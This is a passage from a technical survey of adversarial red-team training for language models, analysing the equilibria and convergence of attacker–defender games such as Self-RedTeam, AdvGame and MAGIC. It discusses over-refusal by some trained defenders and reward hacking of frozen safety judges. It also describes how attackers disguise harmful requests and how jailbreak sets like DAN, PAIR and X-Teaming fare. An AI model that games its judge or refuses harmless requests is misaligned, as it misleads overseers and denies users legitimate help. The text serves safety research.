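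Their proof considers one prompt x at a time. Let M(x) be the highest score that any reply to x can earn. M(x) is at least 0, because the fallback reply exists. The defender could earn M(x) by always giving the best reply, so an optimal strategy must average M(x). Since no reply scores higher, the average can equal M(x) only if every reply the defender gives scores M(x). In the two-prompt game, the defender would have to answer B safely every time.

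Wen and colleagues also choose reward sizes that fit their theorem. The judge's verdict on harm adds or subtracts 1 point, and its verdict on refusal adds or subtracts 0.5. A harmless reply therefore scores 0.5 or 1.5 and a harmful one −0.5 or −1.5, so the sign of the score always matches the verdict on harm. If both verdicts were worth 1 point in Self-RedTeam, a harmful reply to a prompt that the judge labels harmless would lose a point for harm and gain one for not refusing, and its total of 0 would count as safe in Theorem 1.

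Subgame perfection does not correct errors by the judge, which in MAGIC is Qwen3Guard, another frozen safety classifier. Computing the exact equilibrium is also generally intractable for language models, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, so they approximate it by updating the defender and attacker in turn. The defender then trains only on prompts from the current attacker.

*DACE* (2026), which builds on MAGIC's game, calls the guarantee idealised and says that in real training the attacker settles on a few kinds of high-reward prompt and the defender forgets how to resist earlier attacks. *DACE* measures this forgetting as the average rise in attack success rate on a set of earlier attacks. The attacker no longer sends those attacks, so, as with prompt B, the defender loses nothing in training by handling them badly. *DACE* proposes rewarding the attacker for varied strategies and mixing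 old attacks back into the defender's training.

### The equilibrium of AdvGame

The KL penalty is another way to handle prompts that the attacker would otherwise never send. In AdvGame, each player maximises its own reward minus β times the KL divergence from its reference model. The attacker receives a seed request s of class c (harmful or harmless) and writes a prompt x, and the defender replies with y. Paulus and colleagues solve the defender's problem first.

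The attacker determines how often each prompt occurs, but not which reply to a given prompt is best. The defender's problem therefore separates into one problem for each prompt. If R(y) is the reward for reply y, the defender must choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) [R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

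π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Paulus and colleagues print a minus sign in the exponent of Z, which must be a slip.) To see why this is the solution, rearrange the formula to express R(y) in terms of π*(y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The defender can't change the first term. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only solution.

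The attacker's problem has the same form. Its solution ρ* multiplies the reference probability of each prompt x by exp(R̄(x)/β), where R̄(x) is the attacker's average reward when the defender answers x according to π*, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for π* doesn't contain the attacker's strategy, so one can compute the defender's strategy first and the attacker's second. Each step has only one answer, so the equilibrium is unique even though the game isn't zero-sum.

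At this equilibrium, every prompt that the attacker's reference model could write has some probability of appearing, so the defender loses at least a little reward if it neglects prompt B. But the penalty also preserves some probability for every reply that the defender's reference model could write, so the unsafe ones can become extremely rare but never impossible. The same is true of Self-RedTeam when its KL penalty, which Theorem 1 leaves out, is included.

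### Prompts that could come from either kind of seed

The derivation lets the defender use information that it doesn't have in training. In AdvGame, the judge compares replies with the original seed. For a harmful seed, it prefers the reply that better deflects the request by offering safe, related information. For a harmless seed, it prefers the more compliant and useful reply. The reward therefore depends on the seed, and so does the solution, which Paulus and colleagues write as π*(y|c, s, x). But the trained defender sees only the prompt x and, as they acknowledge, has to infer everything else from it, including whether the request is harmful.

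The defender can't make that inference if the same prompt could come from either kind of seed. Take the prompt "How do I open a car door without the key?" An attacker could write it to disguise a request for help stealing a car, or to faithfully rephrase a request from a driver who has locked the keys inside. Suppose the only possible replies are instructions and a deflection, and the reference model gives each half the time. The deflection scores 1 point more than the instructions if the seed is harmful, and 1 point less if it is harmless.

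At AdvGame's β of 0.1, a defender given the seed would choose correctly more than 99.99% of the time. With only the prompt, it must average the two rewards, weighting each by how often the prompt comes from that kind of seed. If the prompt comes from a harmful seed a fraction q of the time, the instructions have an average advantage of (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. At q = 0.4, the advantage is 0.2 and the best strategy gives instructions 88% of the time, to thieves as well as to locked-out drivers. At q = 0.6, it gives them 12% of the time.

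The attacker controls q, because it decides how often to write this prompt for each kind of seed. If the defender usually gives instructions, the attacker gains by using the prompt more for harmful seeds, which raises q. Once the defender usually deflects, the attacker gains by using it more for harmless seeds, which lowers q. Each player's best strategy now depends on the other's, so we can no longer solve for the defender's strategy first. If the set of possible texts is finite, a standard fixed-point argument still shows at least one equilibrium exists, but the derivation no longer shows it is unique.

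Adversarial training makes such overlap likely, because attackers like Self-RedTeam's learn to make harmful and harmless requests look alike.

### What a judge error does to the equilibrium

The formula for π* also shows how errors in the judge's scores affect the defender. Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

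Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, one harmful and one harmless, and the reference model gives the harmful one 30% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 7. If the judge correctly scores the harmful reply 1 point below the harmless one and β is 0.1, these odds are multiplied by e^(−10), or about 0.000045. The harmful reply then appears about once in 51,000 replies.

Now suppose the judge wrongly scores the harmful reply 0.2 points above the alternative. The harmful reply's odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises from 30% to 76%. This small ranking error makes the equilibrium defender much more harmful than the initial model.

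The table gives the harmful reply's probability for other scores and penalty strengths. Its second column gives the equivalent for a pairwise judge. Paulus and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge prefers one reply to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first reply's reward minus the second's.

| Harmful reply's score, compared with the alternative | How often a pairwise judge prefers it | Probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
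|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below | 27% | 14% | 0.002% | Practically 0 |
| 0.2 below | 45% | 26% | 5.5% | Practically 0 |
| Equal | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 above | 55% | 34% | 76% | Practically 100% |
| 1 above | 73% | 54% | 99.99% | Practically 100% |

A judge that prefers the harmful reply in only 55 of 100 comparisons is therefore enough to produce the rise to 76%. A stronger penalty would limit the damage, but it would also weaken training where the judge is right. At β = 1, the harmful reply still appears 14% of the time even when the judge correctly scores it one point lower. The penalty weakens the effect of correct and incorrect scores alike, so no value of β can strongly suppress harmful replies and also prevent the judge's errors from having an effect.

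The reference model provides some protection if it rarely gives the harmful reply. If it does so 0.1% of the time, a wrongful lead of 0.2 points in the judge's score raises the rate to 0.7%, but a lead of 1 point raises it to 96%.

Other systems use weaker penalties or none. Self-RedTeam sets β to 0.01, and its yes-or-no labels make errors large. If the harmfulness reward is either +1 or −1, one wrong label on a reply shifts the score by 2 points. Wen and colleagues set β to zero, so their equilibrium defender gives only the highest-scoring reply, even when other replies score almost as high.

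These probabilities describe the equilibrium, and training may stop well before reaching it. Paulus and colleagues limit their runs to 1,000 steps or 48 hours, whichever comes first.

The training objective also matters. AdvGame's main version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which converts the judge's preferences into rewards through the Bradley–Terry formula. Paulus and colleagues note that these rewards have no upper limit, so they can overwhelm the KL penalty. If the judge always preferred the harmful reply, the implied difference in reward would be infinite and the model would never give the harmless reply. Another version builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning the comparison, and that probability can't exceed 1.

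In the example above, if IPO compares the defender's replies with those of a fixed model, the 55% preference gives the harmful reply an advantage of only 0.05. The probability of the harmful reply then rises from 30% to 41% instead of 76%. But if the judge always preferred the harmful reply, that probability would still reach 98%.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

The preceding examples each concern a specific error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues study more generally when it is safe to optimise an imperfect substitute, or *proxy*, for the true reward (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, 2022). In red-team training, the proxy is the judge's score, and the true reward is whatever the developers wanted that score to measure.

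They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies (ways of behaving) such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the proxy gives 1 point for each room. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2, the proxy would be *unhackable* because it would never reverse a ranking, even though it would still ignore the differences between the rooms.

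This tolerance for missing detail disappears once policies can be random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a proxy is unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, then either it ranks all policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives them all the same value. A set is open if every policy in it can shift its probabilities slightly in any direction and stay within the set. The policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set. A defender with a KL penalty belongs to this set if we count only texts the reference model could write.

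A yes-or-no safety judge shows what the theorem means in practice. Suppose the judge gives +1 to safe replies and −1 to harmful ones, while the true reward is +1 for a safe reply, −1 for a mildly harmful one and −10 for a gravely harmful one. The judge never scores a worse reply above a better one. Yet it prefers the wrong defender here:

| Defender's replies | Judge's average score | True average reward |
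|---|---|---|
| 80% safe, 20% mildly harmful | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% safe, 10% gravely harmful | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Training that moved the defender from the first row to the second would raise its score but lower its true reward. The theorem holds because a policy's value is an average, weighted by how often each action occurs in each situation. If the judge's scores and the true rewards are not proportional, apart from constants that the defender can't influence, some small shift in the weights raises one average and lowers the other. A judge must therefore get the relative sizes of harms right, as well as their order.

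Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies under two natural restrictions, to the set of all policies that score within a given margin of the best and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, such as those that always take the same action in the same situation, but a particular judge need not be such a proxy. In the example above, two defenders that gave each prompt a single fixed reply could still produce both rows of the table. If all prompts were equally common, one defender would give mildly harmful replies to 20% of them, the other would give gravely harmful replies to 10%, and both would reply safely to the rest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the result for finite sets, which is that the points must not all lie on a single line when one plots the policies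 by how often they take each action.

The theorem covers a single learner in a finite environment, so it applies to a defender facing a fixed attacker. Each change in the attacker creates a new environment. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of just one pair of policies, even if training would never encounter either policy, so a hackable judge need not lead to judge exploitation. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. A KL penalty limits optimisation, with the trade-off shown in the AdvGame calculations.

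*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes harmless reversals, but because it uses averages, it can also miss failures that matter for red teaming. Suppose a defender becomes safer on 95% of prompts and more harmful on the other 5%, where the judge is wrong. Its average may still be better than the reference model's, in which case the judge would not count as hackable, even though a hostile user can choose to send only prompts from the 5%.

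## Why the GAN results do not carry over

The equilibrium results for a fixed judge describe where an attacker and a defender could settle, but not whether training would bring them there. Although red-team training resembles a GAN, the convergence proofs for GANs don't apply to it, because each relies on at least one step that red-team training doesn't allow. The finding that two learners with opposed goals tend to circle an equilibrium does carry over, and freezing the judge doesn't prevent the circling.

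### No distribution to match

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof starts from p_data, the distribution of the real examples. A red-team loop has no such examples for the defender to copy, so the proof's first step, writing down the optimal discriminator, is impossible.

A KL penalty gives the defender a target distribution, but errors in the judge's scores shift that target. Nagarajan and Kolter, like Mescheder and colleagues, analyse training around a point where the discriminator gives every sample the same score. With a frozen judge, scores still differ between replies when the defender reaches its target, and only the KL penalty keeps it from moving further toward the better-scoring ones.

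The target also depends on which judge the developers pick. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) used an attacker model to prompt several chatbots for news headlines about Donald Trump. Their toxicity model, trained on safety data, gave GPT-3.5-turbo's headlines a score of 15, where any score above zero means harmful. Perspective API, a popular online detector of harmful content, did not flag them.

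### A scorer that stays behind

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence argument also requires a discriminator that is optimal for the current generator, because the slope of V matches the slope of C only at that optimum. A frozen judge was trained on text that existed before the run began, so its scores aren't fitted to the current outputs. Ma and colleagues describe how a reward model's scores become less and less accurate as training shifts the models' outputs, because the reward model isn't trained on the new ones.

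A frozen judge doesn't meet Heusel and colleagues' weaker requirement either. That requirement applies to the generator's learning rate divided by the discriminator's, and a frozen judge has a learning rate of zero, so the ratio is undefined.

### Learning from sampled scores

Mescheder and colleagues' convergence proof relies on penalizing the discriminator's slope. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but text can't change by less than a token, so a judge of finished text has no slope to penalize.

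Reinforcement learning works around this. If r(y) is the score of reply y, the slope of the average score is

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own replies, so the program can estimate it from samples. Plain reinforcement learning therefore still follows the slope of the average reward, with added noise. Heusel and colleagues' theorem still holds with such noise, so sampling alone wouldn't rule out a similar proof.

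The training methods also rescale the rewards. Bullwinkel and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which normalises rewards as in the Self-RedTeam example, but within a group of outputs for the same request. Four outputs with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 and four with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 then get the same normalised scores, about −0.58 for each of the first three and 1.73 for the last. AdvGRPO normalises each kind of reward separately, adds up the weighted results and normalises again across the batch. With this rescaling, even where the attacker's and defender's rewards are exact opposites, their updates need not be slopes of one shared function V. The stability proofs for GANs fail here at the step where they differentiate those slopes.

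### Rewards that do not cancel

Most red-team systems give one player a reward that the other doesn't lose, such as AdvGRPO's reward for prompt quality. AdvGame's attacker reward has a similar effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge awards points instead of comparing replies. On a harmful seed, a deflection earns the defender 1 point, compliance earns the attacker 1 point, and gibberish earns neither player a point. If gibberish never occurred, the rewards would always add to 1, which is equivalent to a zero-sum game. But gibberish lowers the total to 0, so the players share an interest in avoiding it.

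The faithfulness check in AdvGame adds another one-sided reward. Paulus and colleagues explain that the check is necessary because the judge is not given the attacker's prompt. Without it, an attacker could replace a harmless request with a harmless one on another subject. The defender would answer it properly, and the judge would classify the answer as a deflection of the original request. A faithful prompt therefore beats an unfaithful one, whatever the defender replies.

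A game with one-sided rewards is called *general-sum*. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's global convergence theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem covers only zero-sum games. The local proofs fail at a later step, where they rely on a symmetry of zero-sum games. In those games, the blocks of the Jacobian that describe each player's effect on the other are equal and opposite, so they rotate a displacement without enlarging it, and any damping then shrinks it. One-sided rewards can destroy this symmetry, and the same damping may then be too weak to shrink the displacement.

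### A constant in place of the discriminator

The proofs by Nagarajan and Kolter and by Mescheder and colleagues both rely on damping from the discriminator's updates. A frozen judge is never updated, so it has no row in the Jacobian. The remaining rows are those of the attacker and the defender, and neither theorem implies that these two damp each other.

In a toy example with a judge that never errs, the attacker chooses a harmful or harmless seed, and the defender refuses or complies without knowing which it is. The defender gets +1 for refusing a harmful request or complying with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score.

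Let a be the probability of a harmful seed minus that of a harmless one, and b the probability of a refusal minus that of compliance. Both are zero at even odds. The defender's average payoff is then ab, and the only equilibrium is a = b = 0. The slope of ab is a for the defender and b for the attacker, so simultaneous steps of size 0.1 give

new a = a − 0.1b, new b = b + 0.1a

Squaring and adding shows that a² + b² grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. After 100 steps, the distance from equilibrium has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64.

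The table shows an attacker that starts with 60% harmful seeds playing against a defender that starts at even odds. The last column shows the distance if both players are also pulled back towards even odds with strength 0.2.

| Step | Harmful seeds | Refusals | Distance from equilibrium | Distance with a pull of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 50% | 61% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
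| 32 | 38% | 49% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 47 | 50% | 37% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 63 | 64% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 36% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The defender learns to refuse because most seeds are harmful. The attacker then gains from harmless seeds, so the defender learns to comply, and the attacker gains from harmful seeds again. The generator and discriminator in the Dirac-GAN rotate in the same way. If the players update in turn, as in AdvGRPO, the toy game follows a closed loop instead of spiralling outwards, but it doesn't converge.

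### What the pull does

The pull removes 2% of a and of b at each step. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704, so after 100 steps the distance is 0.22 of its initial value. Near even odds, a KL penalty with β = 0.2 exerts almost exactly this pull if the reference models also choose at even odds. KL penalties on the players can therefore provide the damping that a GAN gets from its discriminator.

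A weak pull may not be enough. At Self-RedTeam's β of 0.01, the distance in the toy game would grow by a factor of 1.49 in 100 steps. It shrinks only if the pull exceeds roughly half the step size, so smaller steps would also help. Steps in the toy game aren't comparable with a neural network's learning rate, so this doesn't imply that Self-RedTeam diverges. MAGIC sets β to zero, so it has no such pull.

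The pull toward the reference models also moves the equilibrium, unless those models are already at it. If the defender's reference model complies 90% of the time, the same pull moves the equilibrium to 58% harmful seeds and 48% refusals. Nor can the pull stabilize every general-sum game. If one-sided rewards made both players gain from raising ab, a displacement with a = b would grow by 8% a step despite the pull, until the probabilities reached their limits.

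Heusel and colleagues' idea of pairing a fast learner with a slow one could also carry over, with the attacker as the fast learner. Their proof requires the fast learner's optimum to change smoothly as the slow learner changes. Without a penalty, the attacker's best choice in the toy game jumps from all harmful to all harmless seeds as b rises through zero. With a KL penalty towards even odds, the best choice becomes a = −tanh(b/β), which is smooth and always pushes the defender back towards b = 0. But the attacker must nearly reach its optimum before each change in the defender, and Bullwinkel and colleagues switch players after a set number of steps, which doesn't guarantee this.

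### Cycles when the seed mix is fixed

Real training runs don't let the attacker choose the seeds. In AdvGRPO, for instance, the developers set the share of harmful requests in the defender's batches. Fixing that share in the toy game would hold *a* constant, so there would be no cycle.

The attacker still chooses how to phrase each request, and that can bring the cycle back. Suppose half the seeds are harmful, and the attacker can present any seed either as a scene for a novel or as a homework question. It uses the novel for a share h of harmful seeds and a share g of harmless ones. Let b₁ be the defender's refusals minus compliance for novels, and b₂ the same for homework. The defender's average payoff is

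(h − g)(b₁ − b₂)/2

With a = h − g and b = (b₁ − b₂)/2, this is ab again. When most harmful requests are framed as novels, the defender learns to refuse requests framed that way. The attacker then frames harmful requests as homework and harmless ones as novels.

Ma and colleagues observed oscillations in real training with a frozen scorer. They trained one toxicity model on 300,000 examples and another on 30,000, then ran the same attacker–defender training with each. With the first model, the two players' rewards rose and fell slowly and moderately. Training was much less stable with the second model, which had overfitted its small data set. The second model's scores were also much larger in scale, which could explain part of the difference. In the toy game, doubling all payoffs makes the distance grow by a factor of 7.1 in 100 steps instead of 1.64. Reward curves can also fluctuate for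 other reasons, so the experiment doesn't prove that the models were circling an equilibrium.

### Games with a KL penalty

Some results in game theory keep the payoffs fixed and apply the damping to the players. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) study a game between two language models that answer the same prompt. A pairwise preference model gives the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a person would prefer reply y to reply y′. Unlike a model that gives each reply a single score, it can represent circular preferences, where people favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

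Each player wants its replies to win, and the two win rates add up to 1. With a reference model μ and a penalty of strength τ, the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the KL terms, which make the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. The paper identifies the solution as a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best.

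Their algorithm, Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent), repeats three operations:

1. It blends the current model with the reference model by multiplying π(y)^(1−ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) for every reply y and rescaling. Here η is the step size.
2. It computes how often each possible reply would beat a reply drawn from this blend.
3. It multiplies the blend's probability for each reply by exp(η × win rate) and rescales again to get the new model.

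The blend supplies the pull towards the reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π*‖π_new) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*‖π_old) + 2η²

where π* is the equilibrium. The first term shrinks the distance, and the second limits the error that a finite step adds. With steps of size 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This bound is loose at the penalties that red-team systems use. At τ = 0.1, it guarantees a distance of at most 0.8 after 1,000 steps. If the equilibrium model refused a prompt nearly every time, the trained model might refuse it only 45% of the time (e^(−0.8)). Guaranteeing 90% would take about 8,000 steps, each an exact update of the whole policy.

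The theorem covers the *last iterate*, the model that training ends with. Munos and colleagues note that ordinary regret-minimising methods may keep oscillating, so that only the average of all past models converges. Using that average means keeping many large models, which takes a lot of storage.

The proof also assumes a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable probability for every reply to every prompt. A language model's parameters affect all its replies at once. The model also learns from sampled comparisons, because nobody can compute the win rate of every possible text. Munos and colleagues therefore describe their neural-network versions only as inspired by the tabular algorithm. On a summarisation task judged by PaLM 2 Large, a version that mixed in some of the reference model beat plain self-play in 59% of comparisons and beat a model trained only against the reference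 in 84%. They didn't tune the methods individually, and they offer the experiment as an illustration rather than a ranking.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes beyond the tabular case and proves that the last iterate converges with high probability for parameterised policies under online IPO, which applies the IPO loss to newly generated replies. It also notes that researchers know less about KL-penalised objectives in that setting.

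Red-team training raises a further problem because the attacker and defender have different tasks. In the IPO version of AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues adapt Nash-MD by having each player compete against an alternative version of itself. Two defenders answer the same prompts, and two attackers rewrite the same seeds. Each player's ideal update requires the other player's equilibrium policy, which is unknown, so the researchers substitute the current blend as their "best guess". The attacker's contest then changes whenever the defender does, and the defender trains on a changing mix of prompts. Nash-MD's theorem assumes a fixed contest, so it doesn't cover this step.

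### Averages and populations

In the toy game, averaging each player's strategy over time gets close to equilibrium even without a pull. Over 100 steps, the attacker sends 49% harmful seeds on average and the defender refuses 52% of the time. These averages are 0.05 from equilibrium, while the players' final strategies are 0.33 away. *Fictitious play*, a method from the 1950s, also uses averaging: it trains each player against the average of its opponent's past strategies.

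Ma and colleagues apply the idea to language models in their Red Teaming Game, in which attacker and defender talk for several rounds and a fixed toxicity model scores the defender's replies. They assume that the game is zero-sum. Their solver keeps a population of attackers and a population of defenders, and each iteration proceeds as follows:

1. A new attacker trains against defenders drawn from the current mix, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A new defender trains against the mix of attackers in the same way.
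2. Both join their populations, and the program fills in a table of scores for every attacker against every defender.
3. A solver finds an equilibrium of this table, which gives each model its weight in the next mix.

Ma and colleagues built a population of attackers because some models do well against the fixed opponent they trained with but immediately lose to other opponents. The attackers also earn a bonus for differing from one another. In a population of five, hateful content made up 4% of one attacker's output and 47% of another's.

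Their Proposition 1 states that the mix converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof treats the solver as a form of fictitious play whose errors shrink to zero. It assumes a concave diversity measure, a bonus that fades to zero, and random errors that average out. It also assumes that the weight of each new model shrinks faster than 1/log t while the weights still sum to infinity, as with 1/t. Most importantly, each new model must come ever closer to a best response. PPO on a language model does not guarantee this, and it may miss an attack that no sampled prompt comes near. The program can also underestimate *exploitability*, which measures how much the players could still gain by switching strategies, because it counts only the gains that PPO finds.

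The guarantee also applies only to the mix, not to each model in it. In the toy game, a defender that always refuses and one that always complies form an equilibrium if one of them is chosen at random for each conversation. If a developer released either model alone, an attacker could beat it every time.

Averaging the parameters of successive models takes fewer resources, and Paulus and colleagues found that generating training data with the averaged model improved safety. But a network's output isn't linear in its parameters, so the averaged model's output isn't the average of the models' outputs, and the theorems about average strategies don't apply to it.

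Freezing the judge helps meet one condition of the GAN results, that the payoffs stay fixed during the game, because a judge that learned would change them. The other conditions are harder to meet.

| Condition | Needed for | Do language models in red-team training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs stay fixed | Nash-MD and Red Teaming Game | Yes, while the judge is frozen |
| The players' payoffs add up to a constant | Nash-MD and Red Teaming Game | Not with one-sided rewards, such as those for faithfulness |
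| Swapping two replies reverses the preference exactly | Nash-MD | Not if the judge favours whichever reply comes first |
| Every reply has its own adjustable probability | Nash-MD | No |
| The program knows exact win rates | Nash-MD | No, it estimates them from samples |
| New models approach a best response | Red Teaming Game | Unknown |
| The developer deploys the whole mix | Red Teaming Game | Not if the developer releases a single defender |

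## Training experiments with a frozen judge

No convergence proof covers red-team training, but several groups have tried it with a frozen judge. Each reports that the trained defender resists more attacks than the original model. Their systems differ in whether one model plays both attacker and defender, and in whether the judge scores replies individually or compares them. The trained models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, while *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play that helped harden a commercial model, GPT-5.6.

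### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues applied Self-RedTeam to Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B, and to an "abliterated" copy of that Llama, modified so that it no longer tends to refuse. The seeds were 26,000 plain requests from the WildJailbreak data set, half of them harmful. Disguised requests from the same data set served as one of the tests. The training algorithm, Re++, is related to PPO but simpler. In both roles, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

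Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B against an attacker that was also learning, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests from 74.2% to 37.2%. To measure how much the learning attacker contributed, they also trained a defender alone on a fixed set of attack prompts. This lowered the ASR to 50.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. Both runs included supervised examples that the original model had written.

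The table gives more results from the Qwen2.5-14B runs. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people shared online. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies over GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
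| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Defender only, with supervised examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with supervised examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

With supervised examples, self-play has no advantage on DAN. Its clearest gain is on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. The supervised examples restore conversational quality but lower safety on WildJailbreak by 10 points. The run without hidden reasoning kept its AlpacaEval score without any supervised examples, so the reasoning format may cause much of the loss that those examples repair. But dropping the format isn't a general solution, because Llama-3.1-8B trained without it answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% under the full method.

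Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with LLM-LAT, another safety training method, on Llama-3.1-8B and found far more over-refusal with LLM-LAT. The LLM-LAT model gave almost no harmful replies, but it answered only 0.4% of the requests in XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless, compared with 94.8% for the Self-RedTeam model.

Attacks that adapt to the model still succeeded after training. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing the reply, succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 21.8% of the time before training and 10.8% afterwards. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so its training does not include multi-turn attacks.

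### AdvGame's case for two models

Paulus and colleagues warn that sharing parameters between the attacker and defender could narrow the range of attacks the model explores, or produce a defender that refuses everything or an attacker too safe to write attacks. In AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B plays against a separate copy of itself. Llama-3.1-8B defends against an abliterated version of itself, modified to suppress refusals, because the ordinary Llama refuses to write attacks.

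Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards because the attacker could win on both kinds of seed by making the defender write gibberish. They expect that such an attacker would never learn the harder skill of disguising a request, which would leave the defender unprepared for disguised requests. Their ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, don't include a zero-sum version, so they don't test this argument about incentives.

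For each seed, AdvGame's attacker writes two prompts, and the defender gives two replies to each prompt that passes the faithfulness check. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt. It then compares the two prompts using those better replies, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. Paulus and colleagues found that this produced a slightly better defender than comparing ordinary replies.

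In the template that Paulus and colleagues published, the pairwise judge scores two replies side by side, each from 0 to 10. A plain refusal of a harmful request gets 3 to 5 points, while a reply that redirects the user to safe, related information gets 8 to 10. Training uses only which reply won, so the judge needs to be consistent only within a pair. A scalar judge must apply the same scale to replies it scores separately, which Paulus and colleagues consider harder to do and easier to exploit.

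### Pairwise and scalar judging

AdvGame has two main pairwise versions, based on DPO and IPO, and a scalar version based on GRPO. Paulus and colleagues compared all three with the original models and with Self-RedTeam, using GPT-4o to judge harmfulness in the safety tests. Arena-Hard, in the last column, tests general chat ability, with another model judging the replies.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Arena-Hard |
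|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame, pairwise DPO | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, pairwise IPO | 7.8% | 13.0% | 91.6% | 64.4 |
| AdvGame, scalar GRPO | 22.3% | 31.7% | 93.6% | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 32.3% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
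| AdvGame, pairwise DPO | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 41.0 |
| AdvGame, pairwise IPO | 6.3% | 43.3% | 78.8% | 39.2 |
| AdvGame, scalar GRPO | 1.5% | 0.3% | 45.6% | 20.7 |

On Qwen, the pairwise versions resist far more attacks than the scalar one at similar compliance rates. On Llama, the scalar version has the lowest ASR but answers fewer than half of the harmless requests, and its chat score drops by more than a third. Much of its safety may therefore come from refusing too often. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 69.3 for the original model to 68.6.

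The pairwise versions have problems on Llama too. They answer 20 to 29 percentage points fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak requests than the original model, and DAN prompts still succeed more than 40% of the time. The Self-RedTeam row for Llama also needs careful reading, because Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves with the published code. Their model answered 72.8% of disguised harmless requests, while Liu and colleagues' own Llama run answered 93.6%.

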